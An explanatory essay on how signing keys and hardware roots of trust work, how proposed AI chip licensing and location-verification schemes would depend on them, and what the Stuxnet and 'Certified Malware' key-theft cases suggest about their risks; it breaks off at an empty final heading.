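# Stolen signing keys and compromised roots of trust as precedent for AI chip licensing

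## What signing keys and roots of trust do

A digital signature is a short piece of data, attached to a file or message, that lets anyone check who approved the file and whether it has changed since. A phone checks one before it installs an update, and a browser checks several whenever it opens a bank's website. Under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence, an advanced AI chip would run only while it held a chip license, a signed message from the chipmaker or a regulator that permits that chip to do a stated amount of work. Anyone who could forge licenses could run the chips without permission. Forging one takes either a copy of the secret key used to sign licenses or a flaw in the checks around that key. Both have happened before in systems with the same basic design, and those cases are the closest thing to test data for chip licensing.

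### Signatures and certificates

A signer first generates two mathematically linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. The signer uses the signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature, but nobody can feasibly derive the signing key from the public key.

RSA, one of the oldest schemes and still common, shows how this is possible. The signer multiplies two prime numbers to get *n*, publishes *n* with an exponent *e*, and keeps secret a second exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* undoes raising it to the power *d*. To sign a message, the signer condenses it to a number *h* with a hash function, which gives a completely different result if even one character changes. The signature is the remainder when *h*^*d* is divided by *n*. The checker raises the signature to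 the power *e*, divides by *n*, and checks that the remainder is *h*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a message that condenses to 4 gets the signature 16 (4^7 is 16,384, which leaves 16), and the check returns 4 (16^3 is 4,096, which leaves 4). Anyone can factor 33 and so find the secret 7, but a 4,096-bit *n* has more than 1,200 digits, and nobody has a practical way to factor it. Real schemes also pad *h* before raising it to the power *d*.

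Checking a signature is pure arithmetic. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, that a valid signature proves that nobody has altered the code and identifies who controlled it at the time of signing. The identification holds only while nobody else has the owner's key. A thief with a copy can make equally valid signatures, which nobody can distinguish from the owner's by inspecting them.

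A verifier needs some reason to think that a given public key belongs to, say, Microsoft. A certificate authority provides one by signing a certificate, which is a statement that ties a name to a public key. In the usual procedure described by Cooper and colleagues, the signer generates the key pair on a well-protected device and sends the public key to the authority, which confirms the signer's identity and returns a certificate. Without an authority, the signer has to get the public key to verifiers by some other route that they can trust.

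The authority's own public key may need a certificate from a further authority, and so on upward. This forms a chain of trust, in which one certificate authenticates the key that signed the file and another authenticates the key that signed the first certificate. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key that the verifier accepts without checking because somebody installed it beforehand. A root usually has a certificate too, but the root itself signed it, so it doesn't prove that the root is genuine. Whether the root can be trusted depends on how it got onto the machine and who could have changed it since.

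Certificates have an expiry date. A time stamp from a separate authority can show that a file was signed before that date, so old software can keep working afterward. If a key leaks before its certificate expires, the issuer can revoke the key or certificate by telling verifiers to stop accepting it, through either a published list or an online service that answers queries. Expiry works only if an attacker cannot set back the verifier's clock. A verifier that never checks for revocation will keep accepting a stolen key until the certificate expires.

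Organisations with valuable signing keys tend to keep them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it on request without releasing it. Someone who breaks into the network around an HSM cannot steal the key, but may still be able to send the device a file and get back a valid signature. NIST's *Security Considerations for Code Signing* recommends protecting keys from both extraction and unauthorized use. An HSM alone mainly prevents extraction, so preventing unauthorized use depends on the procedures around it, such as requiring two or more trusted people to approve each request.

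### Roots fixed in hardware

On an ordinary computer the roots of trust are files, which malicious software with enough privileges can replace. Chipmakers therefore build some roots into the silicon. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The program reads the maker's public key, or a hash of it, from the same memory or from fuses (tiny links that the factory can burn permanently). It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that the device loads first, and runs the firmware only if the check succeeds. The firmware then checks the next program in the same way. This process, called secure boot, depends on the maker keeping its firmware signing key secret.

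Burning a root of trust into hardware stops attackers from replacing it, but the maker can't replace it either, which is a problem if the firmware signing key leaks after a million devices have shipped.

A second weakness is that old firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a security hole in it. An attacker can reinstall that firmware and exploit the hole without stealing a key. Makers counter this with anti-rollback: the device stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and refuses any firmware below it.

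Fuses can hold secrets as well as public keys. A public key in a fuse only has to stay unchanged, and anyone can safely read it. Many chips also carry a device key, a secret unique to each chip that it uses to prove its identity. An attacker who reads a device key even once can do damage.

A device key is mainly used for attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own identity and software. Unlike secure boot, which controls what software a machine will run, attestation gives evidence about the machine to people who may never see it.

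### AMD's keys, from the chip to the root

AMD's attestation system is a good example because AMD publishes its design in unusual detail. Its server processors have SEV-SNP, which encrypts a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) so that the company renting out the server cannot read it. Suppose a hospital rents one of these virtual machines and wants to know, before it sends patient records, that the server is genuine and is running the hospital's own software.

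The hospital sends a random number. The virtual machine passes it to a small separate processor on the AMD chip, which writes a report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the random number, the chip's identifier, its firmware versions and a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. The chip signs all of this. The hospital then works upward, by the steps that Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out:

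1. It downloads the chip's certificate from AMD, along with the two certificates above it and the revocation list.
2. It compares AMD's root certificate with a copy that it already holds. If it simply accepted whatever root came over the network, an attacker on the network could supply a fake.
3. It checks that the root signed the intermediate key, that the intermediate key signed the chip's key, that neither certificate has expired, and that AMD has revoked nothing in the chain.
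4. It checks the signature on the report, and finally the contents: the hash has to match the software that the hospital expected, the random number has to be the one it sent (otherwise the report may be an old one), and the firmware has to be recent enough.

If everything matches, the hospital knows that a real AMD chip with known firmware started a known program, but not whether the program has bugs or whether someone has broken into it since.

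Three keys carry this, and the damage from losing one grows sharply with its height in the chain.

The lowest key is the chip's own, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. The chip uses a one-way function to derive it from secrets in its fuses and its firmware versions, so new firmware brings a new key, and a thief who has the key for one version cannot compute the others. With that key, the thief can forge reports from one chip at one firmware version. Theft of the underlying fused secret is worse because it yields that chip's keys for every version, and Asad and colleagues note that researchers have extracted this secret on one generation of AMD's chips. Even then, the harm is limited to one chip's identifier. A thousand fake machines could use the stolen key, but their reports would all carry the same identifier, so a verifier that counted the machines using each identifier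 would detect the duplication.

A verifier might also have to keep its own blocklist, because AMD's revocation list, in its published format, seems unable to single out one chip. The list follows a standard format that identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lists the serial number of every chip certificate as zero. Asad and colleagues do advise verifiers to consult the list in case AMD has revoked a chip's key.

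According to the same specification, AMD generates each chip certificate on request instead of storing it, and customers may request certificates for firmware versions that do not exist yet. For the processor generation called Milan, the permitted version numbers allow 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million, each with its own key. AMD is unlikely to have recorded that many public keys for each chip at the factory, so it presumably keeps a copy of each chip's secret, or something equivalent, from which to recompute them. The specification does not state this, but if it is true, a break-in at AMD could expose the device keys of a whole product without anyone touching a chip.

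The AMD SEV Key is an example of a maker's certifying key, which a chipmaker uses to certify that device keys belong to genuine chips. AMD has one for each product. Anyone who stole the key for Milan processors could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a Milan processor with any identifier, and sign reports that pass every cryptographic check. Counting identifiers would no longer help much, since the thief could make up a new one each time. AMD could recover by putting the key's intermediate certificate on the revocation list and signing a replacement with the root. Customers could then get new chip certificates, which AMD issues on request. Verifiers that didn't check the list could still accept forgeries for a long time, because the intermediate certificate is valid for 25 years.

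The AMD Root Key is at the top of the key hierarchy. AMD keeps it in hardware security modules (HSMs) and, according to Asad and colleagues, uses it only to sign the intermediate key. Sources differ slightly on where it is kept. AMD's 2020 *SEV KM API Specification* places the root and intermediate private keys in the company's key distribution server, while docs.rs' *Attestation*, a guide for programmers, describes the root key as offline and only the intermediate key as online. Both accounts can be true if part of the "server" has no network connection. AMD's 2025 specification does not cover how many employees are needed to operate the root key. That number would be at least as useful as the key's location to an outsider assessing the risk of theft.

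A thief with the root key could create new intermediate keys, and revocation would not help, because the root also signs the revocation list. Every verifier would have to replace its stored copy of the root with a new one, obtained in a way that does not depend on the old root. AMD also binds the root's public key to each chip, so fixing chips already sold might take more than publishing a new certificate. The only firm limit on the damage is that AMD does not use a single root for all its products. It posts separate root and intermediate certificates for five generations of server processor, so the theft of Milan's root key would not affect the next generation, Genoa. Another product, Siena, shares Genoa's keys, so a theft of those keys would compromise both.

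AI processors already have much of this machinery. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Hopper generation, in which each chip contains a device identity key. At every start, the chip generates a new attestation key and signs its public half with the identity key. The verifier follows the chain of certificates upward, checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the chip's measurements of its own software with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

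### Five ways for a key to fail

Cooper and colleagues list five threats to code signing: theft of the signing key, unauthorized certificates, misplaced trust in certificates or keys, the signing of unauthorized or malicious code, and insecure cryptography. That list suits a company that signs software on its own premises. It fits chips less well, because a chip spends its life in someone else's building with a secret inside it. Insecure cryptography is also a danger of a different sort, since no custodian of a key can prevent it and the remedy is a new algorithm. (AMD lists support for one signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers on its EPYC 9006 processors.)

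For chip licensing, a slightly different division, by what broke, is more useful because a defence against one failure may do nothing about another. For example, a hardware security module (HSM) makes a key very hard to copy but doesn't help when a verifier accepts the wrong key.

- Someone steals a signing key and can then sign anything, on any machine, for as long as verifiers accept it.
- The key stays where it is, but someone gets the signing system to sign a thing that its owner would have refused.
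- A verifier accepts a genuine key for a purpose that its owner never assigned to it.
- A manufacturer builds products around a key that was never properly secret in the first place.
- Someone with access to a device, physically or through software, extracts the secret that it holds.

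## How a chip license would work and which keys it depends on

AI chip licensing is still a proposal, though a milder form of chip licensing is already in commercial use. Intel On Demand, an example given in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a processor. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a much stricter system. Every high-performance data-center AI chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip from operating unless it had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator.

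An export license is a government's permission to ship a chip to another country and has no effect on the chip itself, whereas a chip license lets the chip keep running for a limited time. A regulator that caught a buyer breaking the terms of an export license could stop issuing chip licenses for that buyer's chips, which would halt when their current licenses ran out. Nobody would have to send the chips an "off" signal, which is useful because a smuggled chip may be in an unknown building with no internet connection.

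### Licensing by firmware update

The two most detailed public designs are both by James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold. A license in this design is a small file that names one chip and gives a license number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The licensor signs it. The chip then does the following:

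1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in memory for a license. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (a negative one isn't), and that the signature matches the licensor's public key.
2. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If one passes, the chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
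4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At about 1.75 GHz, a plausible speed for a large AI chip, the license lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.75 × 10^9), or about 571,000 seconds, which is 6.6 days. Petrie chose clock cycles over finer measures, such as arithmetic operations, because the aim is only to switch chips on or off and every chip can already count its own cycles.

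Step 3 is hard to secure because an owner who can rewrite the memory that holds the used license numbers can copy its contents before using a license, restore the copy afterward, and run on the same license forever. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie's preferred fix is to record licenses in fuses, which can't be reset once burned, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse, five years of 6.6-day licenses would use 276 fuses. With 100 fuses, each license would have to last about 18 days, and a stolen chip could then run for up to 18 days after the licensor stopped issuing it licenses. Restarts make the shortage worse, since a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its license.

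For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip instead generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and run only after the licensor has signed that request. An old license won't work because it answers an old request. The drawback is that the chip can't start without a new signature from the licensor.

The firmware file contains the licensor's public key. Only the chipmaker's signature on that file stops an owner from substituting a different public key, so the licensing scheme is no more secure than the key that signs the firmware. Storing the public key in firmware also has an advantage, because if the licensor's private key leaked, the chipmaker could put a new public key in the next firmware release.

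Owners of chips already in use would have little reason to install an update that lets a regulator switch off their hardware. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update or make it a condition of easy access to future chips, and that owners prove through attestation that they have installed it and raised the minimum firmware version. Even if owners comply, the chipmaker might later sign a release with a hole in the license check. The owner of any chip still on an earlier version could then install that release and stay on it indefinitely.

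Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, seems to have the necessary parts. Petrie infers this from a product brief that mentions secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, though the brief doesn't show how much secure memory is free. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a more robust version six. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a later working paper, warns that these protections probably would not withstand an adversary with physical access to the chip. Petrie accepts that weakness in the firmware design because physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

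### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. The paper assumes the attacker is a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could focus on defeating a single check, so Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a minor but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has an allowance left.

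When the power comes on, each block's allowance is zero. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the licensor. The licensor returns a signed license for that number. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, increases its allowance by the licensed amount. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing operations.

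Because each license is tied to a fresh random number, the security blocks need no permanent record of old licenses. In Petrie's example of a million chips over five years, the chance that a new number matches any previously licensed number is about 1 in 10^26. (The paper gives 1 in 10^25 because it counts ten times too many licenses, but the difference doesn't matter.) Stockpiling licenses is also harder than in the firmware design. There, an owner could save license files for use after the licensor stopped issuing them, but a security block loses its whole allowance whenever it loses power.

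A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up around 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, and repeat this for each additional chip.

The factory builds the licensor's public key into the chip's circuit layout, in mask ROM, which can't be changed after manufacture. The chip contains no secret to extract, and stealing the firmware key no longer helps much, since firmware can't alter the licensing blocks. The licensor can't alter them either, so if the private licensing key leaks, every chip with that layout will go on accepting the thief's licenses.

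The redundancy multiplies the work of a physical attack by thousands, but it does not protect against forged signatures. All blocks in the main design check signatures against the same public key or keys, so anyone who can forge a valid signature for one block can do so for all of them.

The design also affects how the licensor can store the key. In Petrie's example, a million chips have a thousand blocks each, and each block needs two licenses a day. That comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The firmware design would need fewer than two per second for the same million chips, and the licensor could prepare them in advance. At 23,000 signatures a second, officials could not keep the key in a vault and approve each use, so the signing would have to be automatic and reachable over a network, at least indirectly. Using one signature to cover all the random numbers from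 a chip would cut the load roughly a thousandfold, but each block would need extra circuitry.

Petrie also sketches blocks that work on different principles, mainly in case someone finds a flaw in the cryptography:

- One type shares a secret 256-bit key with the licensor, instead of checking a public-key signature.
- Another type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and the licensor keeps a copy. For each license the block names 50 positions at random, and the license has to contain the right bits. After 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half of the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50. That takes roughly 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

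A chip with several types of block would also be safer if a licensing key were stolen, because the key would open only the blocks that relied on it. The licensor would have to store the other secrets somewhere else, though, and protect a new database of shared secrets. Anyone who copied that database could unlock the corresponding blocks on every chip it covered.

### Checking where a chip is

One obvious consideration for a licensor is whether a chip is still in the country to which the maker shipped it. CNAS's working paper suggests combining licenses with location verification, so that exporters could sell with much less risk to countries where smuggling is common. Satellite navigation is a poor way to verify location because GPS signals are too weak to penetrate data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

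The leading alternative uses signal delay to estimate where a chip is. O'Gara and colleagues describe a set of landmark servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs its response with its device key. The landmark checks the signature and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the response must have come from within 1,500 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is probably much closer. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area down.

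An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its answers, but this gains little if the regulator assumes the worst about any chip it can't locate. Making a chip look closer is more useful but much harder, because no signal can travel faster than light. If the regulator has assumed ordinary internet speeds, though, an owner could make a chip look closer by using a faster private fiber line or satellite link.

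The timing proves only that whatever holds the device key is nearby. An owner who can read the key out of a chip can ship the chip elsewhere and use a copy of the key in the approved data center to answer the landmarks. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the method works only if owners cannot read the keys in their chips.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. The institute also estimates that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the key needed for location checks is already inside the processors.

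### What a thief could do with each key

A full scheme, with licenses and location checks, depends on five kinds of key. These keys differ a lot in what a thief gains from them, and for some, the gain also depends on which of Petrie's designs the chips use.

Anyone who has the **licensing key** can repeatedly license any chip that accepts it, each time for as much work as the chip allows on one license. In the firmware design, a thief with the key needs only the chips' identifiers, which their owners can read, so the thief could sell license files without showing customers the key. In the hardware design, each license has to be signed for fresh random numbers, so the thief would have to run a signing service or give out copies of the key. In both designs, the licensor might not notice for a long time, because nobody using a smuggled chip with forged licenses would request a genuine one.

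A thief could also use the key for sabotage. In the firmware design, a chip rejects any license whose number isn't higher than the last. If the thief loaded a forged license with the highest possible number, the chip would then refuse all genuine licenses. To do this, the thief would need access to the computer that delivers licenses to the chip. A sensible limit on how far the number can jump would prevent this attack.

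Petrie's 2024 paper warns that chip owners could use a leaked regulator key to make licenses that look authentic. It suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, to sign each license. The 2025 paper describes theft of the key as a complete bypass of the off-switch, and recommends a quorum, HSMs, strong physical access controls, and separate keys for different batches of chips. A fleet of a million chips would need at least 100 keys to keep one theft from exposing more than 10,000 chips, the scale of misuse that the design is meant to prevent.

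The 2025 paper also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the key instead of stealing it. No one could then issue licenses, and the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, as well as using HSMs and physical access controls. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Losing the key would do less damage under the firmware design, because a chip without a license can presumably still install new firmware with a new public key.

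In the 2024 design, a stolen firmware key is at least as dangerous as a stolen licensing key. A thief can sign firmware that skips the license check, never counts down, or contains the thief's own public key. Chip owners who wanted to escape licensing would install it, and rollback protection wouldn't stop them, because the thief can give the firmware a high version number. Petrie points out that a dishonest employee at the chipmaker could do the same without stealing the key, by slipping a backdoor into an official release.

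With security blocks, the same thief could not license a chip. Firmware carries messages to and from the blocks, so malicious firmware could withhold licenses and stop a chip from working, but it couldn't forge the signature a block requires. Malicious firmware might still defeat location checks if firmware controls what the chip's device key signs.

A stolen **device key** lets a thief impersonate one chip. The thief can answer location checks from an approved building while the chip runs somewhere else, and can send false attestations, for example that the chip has installed the licensing firmware or has used up licenses that the owner is hoarding. The thief can't sign a license with this key but may not need to, because a licensor that believes the false reports will issue genuine licenses for the diverted chip, and the chip will accept them.

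Unlocking 10,000 chips this way requires extracting 10,000 keys, unless the maker has kept copies or the means to recompute them, as AMD probably has for its server processors.

**The maker's certifying key.** A thief with this key doesn't need to extract a device key from a chip and can, as with AMD's key, certify an invented one for any chip in the product line. The thief can then respond in that chip's place from wherever the regulator expects the chip to be. A licensor could catch this by keeping its own list of the public keys each chip had when it left the factory and refusing any others. In Petrie's 2024 design, the manufacturer similarly keeps track of every device's public key. An attacker who could change entries in such a list wouldn't need the certifying key.

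**Landmark server keys.** Each landmark must prove that its timing reports are its own, presumably by signing them with its own key. A thief with one such key could falsely report that a distant chip had answered in two milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many landmarks, and describe one protocol that tolerates a certain share of compromised ones. That may not be enough, because the owner can delay the chip's answers to all the honest landmarks, making their measurements too vague to contradict the false report. A regulator would do better to require agreement among several landmarks close to the chip's supposed location. The thief could also cause trouble for honest owners by reporting slow answers from a chip that hasn't moved.

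### Policy as of December 2026

US lawmakers are close to requiring location checks, but not licenses. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some mechanism to show that the chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had approved adding the act to the annual defense bill, the last sign-off it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

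The mechanism doesn't have to involve cryptography. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the version that a House committee approved in March, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. The legal attestations are statements by companies that they still have their chips, not the signed reports that a chip generates about itself. The budget office expects the Commerce Department to need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

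*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a fuller text from June, includes "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" among the options. It gives the Commerce Department a year to write a final rule, which may require companies to report any failure to confirm a chip's location and any evidence of tampering. Under one clause, nothing in the measure directs the department to require features that hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch, or location checks that need hardware changes. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The wording may have changed since, although Eastland's sources described the changes to the chip bills as minimal.

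The Act would let the government find out that a chip had gone missing, but not turn the chip off. If regulators choose the landmark option, the Act would still rely on four of the five kinds of key, all except the licensing key.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Trade groups had made a similar complaint in a July 2025 letter, which asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, replied that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop." It also complained of a catch-22, because the trade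 groups wanted proof at global scale before they would accept deployment at any scale.

The method works on a chip whose owner cooperates. The prototypes can't establish how it would hold up across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners could make a great deal of money by cheating, and the industry is right that nobody has shown that in public. For this reason, the June text requires later assessments of how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms and what it would cost to do so at scale.

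On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require certain foreign cloud providers specializing in AI to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their chips, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center processors, which weakens the claim that tracking is impractical at scale. It is weaker evidence that tracking is secure, because Nvidia introduced the tool to help customers monitor their own equipment, and those customers had no reason to deceive it.

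Support for the chip bills had grown during November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House favored adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. It also describes new scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping supply restricted chips to China.

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters that he was planning legislation to track exported chips and to stop them from booting without a proper license. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae reports that in 2027 he will introduce a bill to require licenses for operating advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its license before it connects. A law with that requirement would need someone to hold a licensing key.

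## Stolen code-signing keys and misused signing systems

The holder of the licensing key would face two kinds of break-in. An intruder could copy the key, or could leave it in place and take over the computers that submit data for signing. People who rely on the signatures can't tell which has happened, because either way they receive a valid signature on something the key's owner never meant to approve.

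A thief who copies a signing key can keep signing with it for years on their own computer, and the owner has no record of it. Someone who misuses the owner's signing system needs access to it for every signature, so the owner can stop them by cutting off that access, although anything they have already signed stays valid. An HSM mainly prevents theft, while checking each request before it reaches the key prevents only misuse, because a thief with a copy of the key never sends a request.

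### Stuxnet's two stolen keys

Stuxnet was a computer worm that targeted Siemens industrial control software and is best known for damaging uranium centrifuges in Iran. It included drivers, programs that run inside the kernel (the core of Windows) and can hide other files from the user. The drivers had valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek Semiconductor and JMicron Technology, and antivirus products often skip files signed this way.

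The public events took less than two weeks in July 2010. *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II* (Gutmann, 2010) collects the early reports. Members of a security forum were discussing Stuxnet by 12 July, and by 16 July the press was reporting that it had a valid Realtek signature. Verisign, the certificate authority that had issued Realtek's certificate, learned of the problem only when the news stories appeared. On 19 July the security company ESET reported a new Stuxnet driver with JMicron's signature. *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* (Sean, 2010), a 20 July post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, noted that Verisign had already revoked the Realtek certificate. The JMicron certificate was due to expire in July 2012, but Verisign soon revoked it too.

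Neither revocation did much to protect computers that Stuxnet could reach. The antivirus company Kaspersky said in Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* that the worm's drivers would still load without warning, and that revocation would only stop the attackers from signing more.

Part of the explanation is that when a certificate authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it chooses the date from which the certificate is invalid, and files time-stamped before that date keep their valid signatures. Otherwise every revocation would break years of legitimate software. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras) reports that the revocation of Realtek's certificate took effect from the day the attackers signed the Stuxnet driver. Under the rules, that invalidated the driver's signature, along with those on any legitimate Realtek files signed after that day.

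The rules matter only if Windows applies them, and it seems not to have applied them to drivers. Windows loads drivers during startup, when it has no network connection for checking a revocation list and no time to spare. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe* describes a 2021 test of whether a local copy of the list would help. The researchers infected a computer with malware whose driver had a revoked certificate, installed the relevant revocation list there, and restarted the computer. The driver still loaded. The test used a much later version of Windows than the ones Stuxnet infected, but the result fits what Kaspersky described in 2010.

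Nobody has established how the attackers got the keys. The two companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led Kaspersky to suggest an insider and Sean to wonder about a physical break-in. F-Secure's staff had earlier speculated about a remote attack on Realtek's source code systems. Another Kaspersky post, Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, raised the possibility that both companies had been infected with Zeus, a common criminal program that collects certificates along with passwords, and that Stuxnet's makers had bought the keys from whoever was running it. Seven years later, Kim and colleagues wrote only that a break-in at the publishers' networks was likely. None of these routes would have needed much skill if the companies stored their keys the way many developers did. Gutmann describes unprotected keys, and signing scripts with the passwords written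 into them.

Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thought that revoking the certificates might have been a mistake. Realtek had signed vast numbers of legitimate drivers with the same key. If Windows had enforced the revocation strictly, those drivers would have triggered warnings during installation, and they wouldn't have worked at all on 64-bit Windows, which requires signed drivers. JMicron makes disk controllers, and a computer that can't load its disk driver may not start. Antivirus companies had already added Stuxnet to their scanners, so revocation offered little extra protection. Gutmann called such keys "too widely-used to revoke" and said he would have left them alone, particularly if they had signed 64-bit drivers. His argument is strong for a worm that scanners can recognize but weaker for a thief who will keep signing new malware, since scanners have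 to catch each new version separately.

For AI chips, the closest parallel is a stolen firmware key. Every chip would be running legitimate firmware signed with that key and would not start if it rejected that firmware, so the chipmaker would face Gutmann's dilemma with much more expensive hardware. A stolen licensing key is easier to revoke in one respect, because legitimate licenses expire within days or weeks anyway and little depends on the old signatures.

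### How common stolen keys are

*Certified Malware*, published in 2017, was the first systematic attempt to find out whether key theft is rare and difficult. Stuxnet might suggest that it is, because it was probably the work of a government.

Kim and colleagues started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers. About one in 67 came with information about its signer. They removed adware and other merely unwanted programs, and looked up the rest on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. That left 153,853 signed files with complete certificate records. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 products flagged it and at most a tenth of the labels suggested adware.

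Only 325 files passed. Of these, 136 had broken signatures, most of them copied from another program. A copied signature doesn't match the file, so any correct check rejects it, but 34 antivirus products missed known ransomware after the researchers added one to it. The other 189 files had proper signatures, which somebody must have made with the real keys. When the study came out, 109 of those signatures were still valid, 43 belonged to revoked certificates, and 37 belonged to expired ones.

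The count of 189 is low mainly because the researchers wanted cases they could examine by hand. A threshold of ten antivirus products instead of 20 would have given them 587 malware samples, and a threshold of five would have given them 1,136. The count is a poor measure of how much signed malware existed, but the 189 samples are useful for seeing where the signatures came from.

The 189 files used 111 certificates. Of these, 75 had signed both legitimate programs and malware, so the researchers inferred that they belonged to legitimate companies and that someone else had gained access to the keys. Theft was the most likely explanation in 72 of those cases. Another 27 certificates had signed only malware, and certificate authorities seem to have issued them after accepting false identities. Of those 27, 22 were in the names of real companies and five were in the names of shell companies.

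The inference about theft held up fairly well when the researchers checked it. They wrote to 23 of the companies, and all eight that replied confirmed they had used the certificates for their own software. Five hadn't known about the malware. One thought someone might have stolen its key, since every developer could access the machines that stored it. Two insisted that the antivirus products were wrong about the files, but the researchers disagreed.

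Certificate authorities had revoked only 15% of the stolen certificates, compared with 41% of those issued to impostors and 80% of those issued to shell companies. Kim and colleagues don't explain the gap, but Gutmann's argument about cost would predict it, because honest software depends on stolen certificates but not on impostors' certificates. They estimated that four out of five abused certificates overall would still be unrevoked more than five and a half years after their first use on malware. Even when authorities revoked a certificate, the malware sometimes remained validly signed. This happened with seven certificates because the authority had chosen a revocation date after the attackers signed their malware. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 follow-up by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found the same mistake again, and also found computers that kept trusting revoked certificates because they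 had never received the revocation information.

Zhao (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, reports more than 3.2 million signed malicious files and over 43,000 abused certificates from 46 certificate authorities. The difference from the 2017 study's count of 189 shouldn't be read as growth, because that study deliberately discarded most of its material. Flaws in the system prevent some of the newer certificates from being revoked.

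A licensor might be as slow to notice a stolen key as the five companies that learned of their thefts from a researcher's email. The malware signed with those companies' keys left public evidence, because malware spreads and antivirus firms collect it. Forged chip licenses would go only to data centers that wanted them, and the people there would have no reason to submit them to a malware database such as VirusTotal.

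### Nvidia's expired certificates

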